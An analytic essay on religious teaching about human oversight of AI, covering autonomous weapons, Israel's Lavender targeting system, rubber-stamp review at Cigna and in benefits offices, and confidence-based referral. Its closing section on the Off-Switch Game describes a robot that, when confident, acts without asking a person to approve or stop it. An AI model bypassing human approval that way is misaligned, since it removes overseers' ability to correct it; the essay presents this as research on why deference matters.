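According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish version of the Vatican's own news report, the 2026 paper claims that obeying the laws of war is indispensable but not enough, because obedience leaves open whether anyone may delegate lethal force in the first place. George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War shows why someone might think so. He had an enemy soldier in range who was running along a parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, and a weapon that followed every rule would have fired. Orwell did not, because the man had stopped looking like "a Fascist" and started looking like a fellow creature.

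Orwell's example also exposes a difficulty, because a gunner who shells a map reference doesn't see his victims either. If killing always required recognising the victim as a person, most long-range warfare since 1914 would be wrong, not only the autonomous kind. The Holy See accepts some of this. Tomasi objected to drones as well, and according to the 2026 paper, quoted in Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, AI makes war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data". But the argument against autonomous weapons doesn't need so strong a premise. The gunner's commander has at least chosen the place and time of the attack and can be asked why, whereas nobody chooses the specific attack made by an autonomous weapon that roams an area for hours.

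Balestrero told the experts in March 2024 that machines are "objects and not subjects" and can't be accountable for what they do (Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024)). The convention's members, including the United States and Russia, had already accepted this in 2019, when they adopted guiding principles under which accountability cannot pass to machines.

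They disagree about whether responsibility can always be traced to a person. Suppose a commander releases a tested weapon against armoured vehicles, and it destroys a tractor pulling a trailer full of refugees. She did not intend this, the manual did not warn of it, and the engineers can't explain it. Courts usually require intent or knowledge for a war crime, so probably no one has committed one. The same is often true when a frightened soldier honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank, so the gap in criminal liability is not peculiar to machines. But the soldier can say what he thought he saw, and his officers can then retrain him or take away his rifle. The 2026 paper tries to restore something like this by asking for documented roles, system records and operational logs, and by holding designers and trainers answerable along with commanders.

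The remaining argument is that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that when these weapons become the combatants, the burden of responsibility disappears, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict" (Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026)). The threshold falls because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers face milder political consequences for attacking. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the Red Cross committee's blog, adds that whoever authorised the killing "is never made to look the killing in the eye".

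The Holy See offers no data for this causal claim. It applies to cruise missiles and piloted drones too, and cheap autonomous drones may also help a weaker country to deter an attack. The paper of November 2026 contains a version specific to autonomy, which is that opposing algorithms could react to each other in unforeseen ways and escalate a clash before anyone can stop it. Something comparable happened in the American stock market in May 2010, when automated trading helped to push share prices down by about 9 per cent, and most of the loss reversed within the hour. The exchanges afterwards cancelled the most absurd trades, which armies can't do with a missile strike.

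### Magnifica humanitas on lethal force

Leo XIV drew these arguments together in §§197–200 of his encyclical. The central sentence is in §198, where he writes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". His reason is that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person, and so cannot be reduced to calculation. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes §198 in its explanation, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*.

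Unlike the encyclical's warning about jobs and loans, this sentence omits the word "fully". Leo also allows no exception for machines that perform better than humans, because his premise, like that of *Antiqua et nova*, concerns what a machine is.

He then sets conditions for any military use of AI. He wants responsibility defined at every stage from design to use, as the 2025 note called for with AI in general. There must be time for human judgment, civilians must be protected, and decisions must be traceable, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what and based on which information. He writes that the decision to use lethal force may not be left to "opaque or automated processes" and must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

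"Self-aware" is an odd way to describe control in English. The Spanish report of the November paper, which repeats the phrase, uses *consciente*, which can simply mean "aware". On that reading, the person in control has to know what he is approving, which is close to the "informed" oversight that Leo asked for in October.

The condition about time is the most useful advance on Francis, who never said whether the person making the judgment needed time. Armies will resist this condition most, because they want these systems largely for their speed, and the side that finds and hits targets faster usually wins the exchange. In its November paper, the Holy See says that speed must not be the supreme criterion, and that screens and procedures must give the people in charge a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. If the pace of operations makes this impossible, nominal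 supervision does not count as control.

The Holy See also wants human control to continue when communications fail. Jamming is one of the main reasons for making a drone autonomous. A drone that loses its radio link can carry on alone or abort, and the Holy See's position, taken literally, requires it to abort. That would put an army under attack at a serious disadvantage.

### Arkin's soldiers and Arkin's robots

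Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument on the other side, most fully in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He begins with how human soldiers behave. The US Army surveyed American troops in Iraq in 2006, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half of the soldiers, and a smaller share of the marines, agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops who were angry or had seen heavy combat behaved worse.

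Arkin thinks machines could avoid several causes of wrongful killing in war. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, while a frightened soldier might shoot too early. It also has no desire to avenge dead friends. It can combine information from many sensors, and it need not interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what it already expects. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made that mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

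Arkin's design includes a component he calls an ethical governor. Before the robot fires, this software compares the proposed attack with rules derived from the laws of war and the mission's orders. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and its orders require the attack. The software then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians, and it blocks the attack if the expected harm is still out of proportion. Arkin thinks the robot should do better than human soldiers, but he doesn't require it to be perfect. He has also supported a moratorium until someone shows that it meets this standard.

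Much of the theology doesn't answer this argument. Arkin agrees that his robot has no conscience, but he would say it doesn't need one to refrain from shelling a hospital. If robots would kill 40 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would kill 100, anyone who insists on using soldiers has to justify the 60 additional deaths to the victims' families.

But Arkin's evidence shows only how badly soldiers can behave, and his case that robots would do better rests on engineering hopes. A governor that forbids shooting civilians is no use if the robot mistakes a shepherd for a fighter because he carries a rifle. The proportionality check has the problem of the apartment block, because a human programmer has to decide beforehand how much civilian harm a military advantage can justify. But machine perception has improved enormously since 2009, and the Holy See would be unwise to rely on its failures.

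States that oppose a treaty rely more on legal arguments. They point out that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, autonomous or not. An attack that strikes civilians indiscriminately is illegal whether a person or a machine aims it, and states should review a new weapon's legality before they use it. American policy since 2012 has also required commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These states argue that a ban would outlaw a technology that may make attacks more precise, and that the governments most likely to misuse it would ignore the ban.

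The last point is the hardest for the Holy See. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change can let a drone that needed human permission to fire one day fire without it the next. The logs the Vatican wants would help investigators after an attack, but only if the army involved hands them over.

### The religious reply, and some religious doubts

The Holy See's answer to the lawyers relies partly on the Martens Clause. The clause first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899 and provides that where treaties are silent, people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. The legal scholar Diego Mauri sees the clause as a way to give the moral objection legal force. If public conscience rejects killing by machine, such killing may be unlawful even without a new treaty, and 163 votes in New York are some evidence of public conscience.

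The argument is suggestive, but governments dispute how far the Martens Clause restricts weapons on its own. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, yet did not find those weapons unlawful in all circumstances. The Holy See would also have less need for the treaty it has repeatedly requested if the clause already prohibited autonomous weapons.

The religious reply to Arkin is that he counts results when the question is what a person may do. In 2024 Balestrero quoted Francis to the effect that an ethical decision takes account of the values at stake and the duties that follow from them, as well as the outcome. Catholic moral teaching holds that some acts are wrong even when they prevent greater harm, and Leo puts handing lethal decisions to machines among them by calling it "not permissible". Someone who does not share that teaching will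 find the 60 extra deaths hard to justify.

A second reply does not depend on doctrine. The emotions that Arkin wants to remove include pity as well as rage. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and a ruler planning a massacre has to worry that his troops will refuse too. He would have no such worry about machines whose governor he had programmed himself.

The two sides could also agree on more than they do. The encyclical does not forbid an army to put Arkin's governor on a weapon that a human soldier fires. The soldier would decide to shoot, and the software could block the shot if the target were a hospital. This would secure part of what Arkin promises without any machine deciding to kill, just as a benefits program can approve claims without being able to refuse them. The 2026 paper accepts AI for protecting civilians, for early warning and for verifying arms control. The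 combination fails only where the machine has to act faster than a person can, or out of radio contact.

Few religious writers reject the ban outright, but some are more open to autonomous weapons than the Vatican is. The American evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement affirm in its article on war that AI may reduce the loss of life and give non-combatants greater protection, as Arkin hopes. They require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables. Read literally, this allows an autonomous strike that officers review only afterward, although the signers also deny that anyone can delegate human agency in war.

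An article from Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, supports the Vatican's view and suggests a partial ban that depends on context. Context matters because some autonomous weapons don't target people. A ship's automatic gun, for example, selects and attacks incoming missiles faster than any sailor could. The Red Cross committee would ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and would restrict the rest. The Holy See's proposed ban covers systems that select people as targets or are likely to cause incidental casualties, so it would probably allow the ship's gun on the open sea, though the Holy See's moratorium on all lethal autonomous weapons might not.

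### Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated almost everyone in the territory from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Commanders decided how high a rating made someone a target, so the number of targets depended on the threshold they chose.

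Officers approved each name on Lavender's list, and aircrews dropped the bombs. But the sources said that the army did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and said that he had "zero added value as a human". The benefits official had two minutes, six times as long. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, roughly 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

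The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and it has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. By this account Lavender only supported human decisions, whereas by the officers' account it had in practice taken over the choice of whom to kill. In both accounts, a human approved every strike.

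Whether a ban on machines that decide would cover such a system depends on the wording.

| Wording | Source | Does it reach Lavender as the officers described it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions | The definition in the Geneva talks | No, because officers approved the targets and aircrews attacked them |
| Weapons that "operate without human control or supervision" | A statement by the Holy See Mission to the UN, welcoming the Secretary-General's call for a ban | No, because there was supervision, however slight |
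| Lethal decisions handed to "opaque or automated processes" | Leo XIV's encyclical | Probably, because officers did not know why a name was on the list |
| Supervision in name only does not count as control | The Holy See's paper of November 2026 | Yes |

The Holy See's moral teaching therefore covers more than the treaty it has asked for. A government could sign a ban on autonomous weapons and keep a system like Lavender without violating the ban. The November paper narrows this gap by including recommendations in its account of human control, but the paper is about autonomous weapons, and the two-year mandate that the conference agreed covers only those.

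Widening the ban to every system that recommends a target would be a mistake. Armies have always kept lists of suspected enemies, and a radar operator also acts on a machine's output. A workable rule would have to govern how long people have to consider a recommendation, whether they can see the evidence, and how often they reject it. The encyclical's demand for traceable decisions matters because a log of when an officer opened a file and when he approved the strike would do much to settle whether the army or its own officers were telling the truth.

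One of the gravest allegations, made by Abraham's sources and disputed by the army, is that the army permitted the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked. An allowance like that is a calculation made in advance, of the kind the Holy See says cannot replace judgment. If the report is right, human commanders set the allowance, and an officer who spent an hour reviewing every file would still have been applying it.

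## The objection that human sign-off only legitimizes automation

A person approved every strike on Lavender's targets, which allows the Israeli army to say that people choose whom it attacks. Some critics argue that requiring a person to sign off on each result changes few results but makes everyone more willing to accept the machine. This legitimation objection, also called the fig-leaf objection, is a serious problem for religious bodies, because a pope or a synod that asks only for a human decision may be making automation easier.

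### How a safeguard turns into cover

An institution usually buys an algorithm so that fewer people can handle more cases. If the benefits official still spent 21 minutes on every file, the fraud program would save the office very little money, so the office has a reason to shorten her reviews. When she has two minutes per file and a screen that makes agreeing with the program easier than disagreeing, she begins to defer to it.

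The office still obeys the rule that a person decides. If a newspaper finds the warehouse worker, the director can point to the official who signed his refusal. If a legislator asks whether a machine is refusing claims, the director can truthfully say no. If the office had proposed to refuse claims automatically, the legislator might have asked how often the program was wrong. The promise of a human decision made that question seem less urgent.

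Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents that call for human oversight, by which he means a person's judgment on a particular result at the moment the algorithm produces it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

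He thinks the first group is the easiest to evade, because on a literal reading any nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the restriction. Such a law may even encourage an office to add a rubber stamp. Britain's data protection authority says that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it, but none of the seven stricter documents defines "meaningful". Green infers from them that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. He doubts that the first two improve decisions and, based on experiments with human reviewers, thinks the third is nearly unattainable.

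Green's best example of legitimation is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing a man named Loomis. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but allowed it as long as judges used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to use a score that may only inform sentences they would have reached anyway, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He concludes that the court, which was unwilling to allow COMPAS without human oversight, had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

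Green's evidence that reviewers perform badly is stronger than his evidence that sign-off wins acceptance for bad systems. He shows that agencies and courts cite human review when they defend an algorithm. The Austrian employment service, for instance, promoted its program for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Green can't show that the service would have dropped the program without this defense. The Wisconsin case comes closer, since the judges made their approval depend on the safeguard.

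### The person who takes the blame

Sign-off also affects who gets punished. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems in aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare, and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, according to a summary of her idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology. We Robot's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* reports that, in the history of the autopilot, she found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automatic control replaced human action.

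Green gives a more recent example, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer were later disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, so an officer using it properly would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to introduce the system.

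The detective was at fault, and Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough. But an operator who is at fault can still take blame that belongs mostly to others, as the benefits official might for refusing the warehouse worker.

### A thousand signed decisions

An invented example shows how little a week of sign-off can change. An office has 1,000 cases, and its algorithm gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers have 40 hours, or an average of 2.4 minutes per case. They spend ten minutes on each of 200 cases and half a minute on each of the others, which they approve without really examining them.

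If the 200 results the reviewers examine are typical, 20 are wrong and 180 are right. The reviewers catch half of the errors, so they fix 10, but they also wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the correct results, which adds 9 new errors. The office ends the week with 99 errors instead of 100, all of them now signed by a person.

Suppose the algorithm makes E errors in N cases, and reviewers examine a share s of the cases, catch a share c of the errors they examine, and wrongly overturn a share f of the correct results they examine. The number of errors left is E − s × (c × E − f × (N − E)). The table changes one assumption at a time and rounds to whole errors.

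| What changes | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 99 |
| Reviewers examine all 1,000 cases | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they examine | 16 | 9 | 93 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 1 per cent | 10 | 2 | 92 |
| The 200 cases they examine contain 60 of the errors | 30 | 7 | 77 |
| The algorithm makes only 50 errors to begin with | 5 | 10 | 55 |

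Giving reviewers more time helps least, though it is the most obvious remedy. Spending ten minutes on every case would take more than four working weeks instead of one and remove only four more errors, because these reviewers are nearly as likely to spoil a good result as to correct a bad one. Sending them the right cases helps far more and takes no extra hours.

The last row shows that sign-off can do harm. Reviewers with these skills do more good than harm only if the algorithm is wrong in more than one in eleven of the cases they examine. If it errs less often than that, reviewing typical cases makes the results worse, because there are too few errors to find.

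The table gives every error equal weight, however, and a benefits office might not. Suppose the algorithm recommends refusal in all 1,000 cases. Reviewers fix 10 errors, so 10 people receive support they were owed, and add 9 errors, so 9 people receive money they were not owed. Anyone who thinks it much worse to refuse a family its rent than to pay one undeserved claim will consider the review worthwhile. But another 90 people are still wrongly refused, and their refusal letters now carry an official's name.

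### The Cigna doctors

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna rejected small claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and a computer flagged claims that did not match. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

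Cigna's records showed that its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time. At the average pace, that would have taken about 40 hours, the same time the imaginary reviewers had for 1,000 claims.

Money drove the design, which fits the legitimation objection. Refusing a claim after a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the typical test on the list, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about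 $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. Besides failing to catch mistakes, the quick signatures made it cheap enough to refuse claims in large numbers, while the company could still say that a doctor had made the decisions.

One patient, Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found in his favour, and Cigna eventually paid. The company expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal. At that rate, roughly 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone reading the file.

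Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of these refusals were wrong. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee had asked the company for documents. The committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public scheme for older Americans, won about 80 per cent of their appeals against refusals to authorise treatment in advance. But that is a different process, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence of how often PxDx refusals were wrong.

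Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that no one goes without care because the review happens after treatment. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that when patients sued, Cigna called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A list that a computer applies to each claim is an algorithm by the ordinary definition, though a very simple one, and the legitimation objection doesn't depend on advanced AI.

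### Whether religious demands invite the charge

The minimal religious demand, that decisions remain with people, is the most vulnerable to this objection. Cigna could have adopted that demand as policy without changing how its doctors worked. In the written text of his G7 address, Francis set a stricter standard by saying that deciding requires a practical evaluation, which Cigna's batch sign-offs would have failed.

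Requiring an identifiable person may place responsibility on someone with little control. *Dealing Responsibly with Responsibility*, an essay from Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church, an international network of Catholic ethicists, warns that responsibility will "diffuse" as systems decide more, until nobody can tell whether it lies with the programmer, the company or the user. It argues that people must therefore stay in control and remain identifiable. The Detroit detective and the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter were both identifiable, but Elish's work suggests that the easiest person to identify is often the one with the least control, which the essay does not consider. The Vatican's 2025 note is less open to this objection because it traces responsibility from those who develop a system to those who use it. Isaiah, too, directed his woe at the people who write oppressive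 decrees and so deprive the poor of judgment.

Leo XIV raises part of the objection himself in §109 of *Magnifica humanitas*, where he warns against limiting communities to "mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere". Suppose the benefits office invites a panel of tenants to monitor its refusals and gives them plenty of time and access to any file. The office has already decided what counts as a sign of fraud, which past cases the program learned from and where to put the cut-off. The tenants can find individual mistakes, but they have no say in whether irregular wages should raise anyone's score. Meanwhile, the director can now tell the press that the community oversees the program.

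Leo's warning is therefore about more than reviewers having only two minutes per file, because even a panel with unlimited time would have arrived too late. Two nearby passages, quoted in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, support this reading. In §104 Leo says that a system designed to treat some lives as less worthy has already brought in criteria that contradict human dignity, and no reviewer at the end of the process can remove them. In §108 he asks for effective oversight "grounded in participation and subsidiarity", which the magazine takes as a call for the public to share in governing AI.

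He does not acknowledge that his own demand for human oversight could help an institution sell a bad system. The Holy See comes closer to this point in its November 2026 weapons paper, where it refuses to count nominal supervision as control. *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, a response to the encyclical by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, which is outside the churches, adds that people's judgment can weaken even with an uncritical "human in the loop".

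Religious writers could strengthen the objection by citing the commandment against false witness. A doctor's signature under the words "not medically necessary" implies that a doctor has judged the case. Van Terheyden read it that way at first, and complained that someone who knew nothing about him had second-guessed a clinical decision. According to ProPublica, no one had made a clinical judgment. If Cigna had written that a computer could not match his test to his diagnosis, he would have known at once what to dispute. On this argument, signing without reviewing the case is wrong even when the result is correct, because it misleads the patient.

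### Why keep a duty that people perform badly

Defenders of human sign-off reply that people still have a duty even when they perform it badly. Hospitals keep the rule that surgeons must wash their hands, even though surgeons sometimes break it, because the rule lets hospitals discipline them. If legislators responded to rubber-stamping by dropping the requirement that an official decide, the benefits office would have little reason to keep any officials, and the warehouse worker could no longer complain that nobody had considered his claim.

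The lawsuit against Cigna supports this reply. The patients, who sued in July 2023, said their health plans promised that a medical director would determine what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that the plan's wording does not let Cigna leave the decision to an algorithm and have a medical director merely push "the button". He reached this conclusion even while assuming that he owed Cigna's interpretation the greatest deference the law allows.

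In the same order, the judge dismissed every patient's claim for unpaid benefits because they had not shown which terms of their plans entitled them to the money. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that their challenge to how Cigna made its decisions survived because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. A judge may therefore hold a company to its promise of human review even if the company made it only for show.

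The ruling came early in the case, and for the disputed claim the judge assumed that the patients' account was true. As of August 2026, no court had decided whether Cigna did what they allege. Three of the six patients had already lost the right to sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx refusals come with a particular letter, which the three never received, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica counted. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

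The duty therefore didn't help patients who couldn't show how Cigna had handled their claims. One of the two who remain says he learned about PxDx only from ProPublica's article. An applicant with less luck, or no lawyer, would have no way of knowing that anyone had violated his right.

A director can answer for a fully automatic system, so defenders go too far when they claim, as they sometimes do, that nobody can be held to account without a human decider. A legislature could make the benefits office compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, whether an official or a program made the decision. This might also protect the official, since the office would gain less by blaming her. But to be compensated, the warehouse worker would have to prove that the refusal was wrong. A duty to consider his case lets him object that nobody considered it, which matters to religious writers because they think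 he was owed that consideration whatever the result.

Green objects to treating human oversight as the reason a doubtful algorithm is safe to adopt, but he does not want to abandon oversight or ban governments from using algorithms. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, he would require it to produce evidence that its reviewers improve the decisions. The office with 1,000 cases would have to report that a week of review had reduced its errors from 100 to 99.

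## Religious proposals for making human oversight real

A reviewer who signs without examining the case usually lacks time, information or the power to change the result. The benefits official lacked all three in the year of the ticked box. She had two minutes per file, her screen did not show that the program looked only for fraud, and she needed a supervisor's signature to approve a claim. Religious writers have proposed changes to software, to the law and to their own institutions that would give her some of what she lacked. Almost none of these proposals comes with the evidence Green would require, so for now one has to work out what each would change in an office like hers.

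### A program that stops when in doubt

The best-known proposal about software comes from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who studied engineering before theology and has advised Popes Francis and Leo XIV on AI. He calls it algorethics, a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics". The ThinkND podcast *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4* traces the term to 2018. Benanti (2025) recalls that Francis first used it in November 2019, in a speech on the dignity of children in the digital world.

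In *Artificial intelligence changes the way we do all things* (2020), an interview with the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, Benanti said that ethical choice is typically human but must "to some extent" become a competence of the machine. This is in tension with the Vatican's later claim that only human beings are moral agents. In *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR, he described a more modest version, in which engineers would translate values, principles and norms into a form that a machine can process and "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine. When in doubt, it would ask a person to validate its decision instead of answering only yes or no.

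In the same interview he compared working with AI to the way rescue workers use dogs. The dog signals where someone may be buried, and people decide where to dig.

Engineers already have a simple way to build part of this. Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud score with a program that recommends paying or refusing each claim and estimates the chance that its recommendation is right. If that estimate is above a set threshold, the letter goes out. Otherwise, an official receives the file with no decision preselected and a note on what lowered the confidence, such as an income that does not match the employer's tax filing. The official then has fewer files to review and knows where to look in each.

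In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the best place to set such a threshold for machines that read printed characters. A person should review a case whenever the expected harm of leaving it to the machine exceeds the burden of reviewing it. If the program's confidence is p, the chance of a mistake is 1 − p. If the office considers preventing one wrongful refusal worth k reviews, it should refer every refusal for which (1 − p) × k > 1, or every refusal with a confidence below 1 − 1/k. The table applies this rule to an invented batch of 500 recommended refusals, at 14 minutes per review.

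| Reviews the office would spend to prevent one wrongful refusal | Refer if confidence is below | Files referred | Official's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 per cent | 150 | 35 hours |
| 20 | 95 per cent | 250 | 58 hours |
| 100 | 99 per cent | 400 | 93 hours |

The program can supply the confidence, but it can't supply the number in the first column, which expresses how much a family's rent matters compared with an official's afternoon. An article on Robohub, a robotics website, treats this as an economic question, in which the cost of errors determines how accurate an algorithm must be to be worth using. That is sound but incomplete, because the warehouse worker, rather than the office, bears most of the cost of a wrongful refusal. A director who counts only her own costs will therefore choose a low threshold, and she can lower it further when a backlog builds up. Lowering it from 99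 to 80 per cent saves her 58 hours on this batch and takes a change to one setting, which applicants can't see.

The rule also assumes that the official decides every referred case correctly. If she catches only half of the mistakes, each review prevents half as many errors, and an office willing to do 20 reviews to prevent one error should refer cases below 90 per cent instead of 95. An office with careless reviewers would then have a reason to automate more, when it might do better to give them more time.

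### What the person no longer sees

Benanti describes a person validating the machine's decisions when it is uncertain, so the machine settles the other cases alone. At the 95 per cent threshold, 250 of the 500 refusals go out without anyone having read the file. Francis had said that decisions must always be left to people, and Benanti's 2025 article presents that distinction between choosing and deciding as a limit nobody may cross. Taken literally, that limit rules out the 250 refusals his own proposal leaves to the machine.

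One way to reconcile the two is to let the program automatically pay the claims it is confident about and send every refusal to an official. The program's uncertainty would affect only how long she spends on each refusal. With about 93 hours for the 500 refusals, she could give half an hour to each of the 150 most doubtful and three minutes to each of the others. A person would then decide every refusal, but for 350 of them she would have little more than the two minutes that caused the problem.

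The program can also assign high confidence to a wrong decision. Suppose it learned from past cases in which a mismatch like the warehouse worker's nearly always meant fraud, so it gives his refusal a confidence of 97 per cent. Its data have no field to record that an employer reported two months' wages as one. The program therefore does not flag the case as doubtful, and the refusal letter goes out without anyone checking it, just as nobody digs when the dog in Benanti's comparison stays quiet.

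Some wrong refusals would go unreviewed even if the program were well calibrated, meaning that its recommendations at 97 per cent confidence were right 97 times in 100. Of the 150 refusals in the batch with a confidence between 95 and 99 per cent, four or five would be wrong, and a 95 per cent threshold would send none of them to a person. An overconfident program would leave more errors unreviewed. The office can tell whether its program is overconfident only by checking cases that the program did not refer. If officials opened 40 of these at random each week, at 14 minutes each, the check would take a little over nine hours. After ten weeks, they would have found about 12 errors in 400 files if the true error rate was 3 per cent, and about 40 if it was 10 per cent. Mixing these files in with the referred ones, unmarked, would keep officials from treating the check as a formality.

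Outside the laboratory, this kind of referral is used mainly when the doubt is about a fact, as when a sorting machine can't read an address. In a more demanding example from medicine, Google researchers in 2023 described CoDoC, which learns when to rely on a diagnostic program and when to defer to a doctor. In a test on past British mammograms, rather than a trial in a clinic, it cut false alarms by a quarter without missing more cancers.

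### Doubt about values

Benanti wanted something harder. The official may have every fact about the warehouse worker and still wonder whether the man should lose his home over one late document, while a program can be certain of the facts and have no representation of that question.

*Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the ethics of recommender systems (programs that choose what people see online), acknowledges that defining such values and building them into models remains difficult, partly because research has found that the values people want from AI vary greatly between societies. It points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system starts out uncertain about what people want and infers it from their behavior. Stuart Russell, who met Leo XIV in October, helped develop this approach. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why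 the uncertainty matters.

Suppose a robot is programmed to serve a person's interests and can act at once, do nothing, or ask her to approve or stop the action. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she knows what she wants and will stop a harmful action, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by asking. If it puts the chance of benefit at 99.9 per cent, acting is worth 9.98 and asking 9.99, so even a slight delay gives it reason to act without asking, whether or not its estimate is right.

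The result also depends on how accurately she judges. If she is right only a fraction q of the time, deferring is worth 10q − 4. At 60 per cent this equals 2, and asking her no longer gains anything. A hurried official could easily do that badly, so the mathematical case for deferring to a person, like the threshold rule, weakens as her working conditions worsen.

A system that learns values from behaviour may also learn the wrong ones. If it had watched the benefits officials in their worst year, it would have recorded them refusing nearly every claim scoring above 80 and seldom opening the folder. It could reasonably infer that this is what the office wants, when the officials wanted to go home on time and avoid asking a supervisor for a signature.

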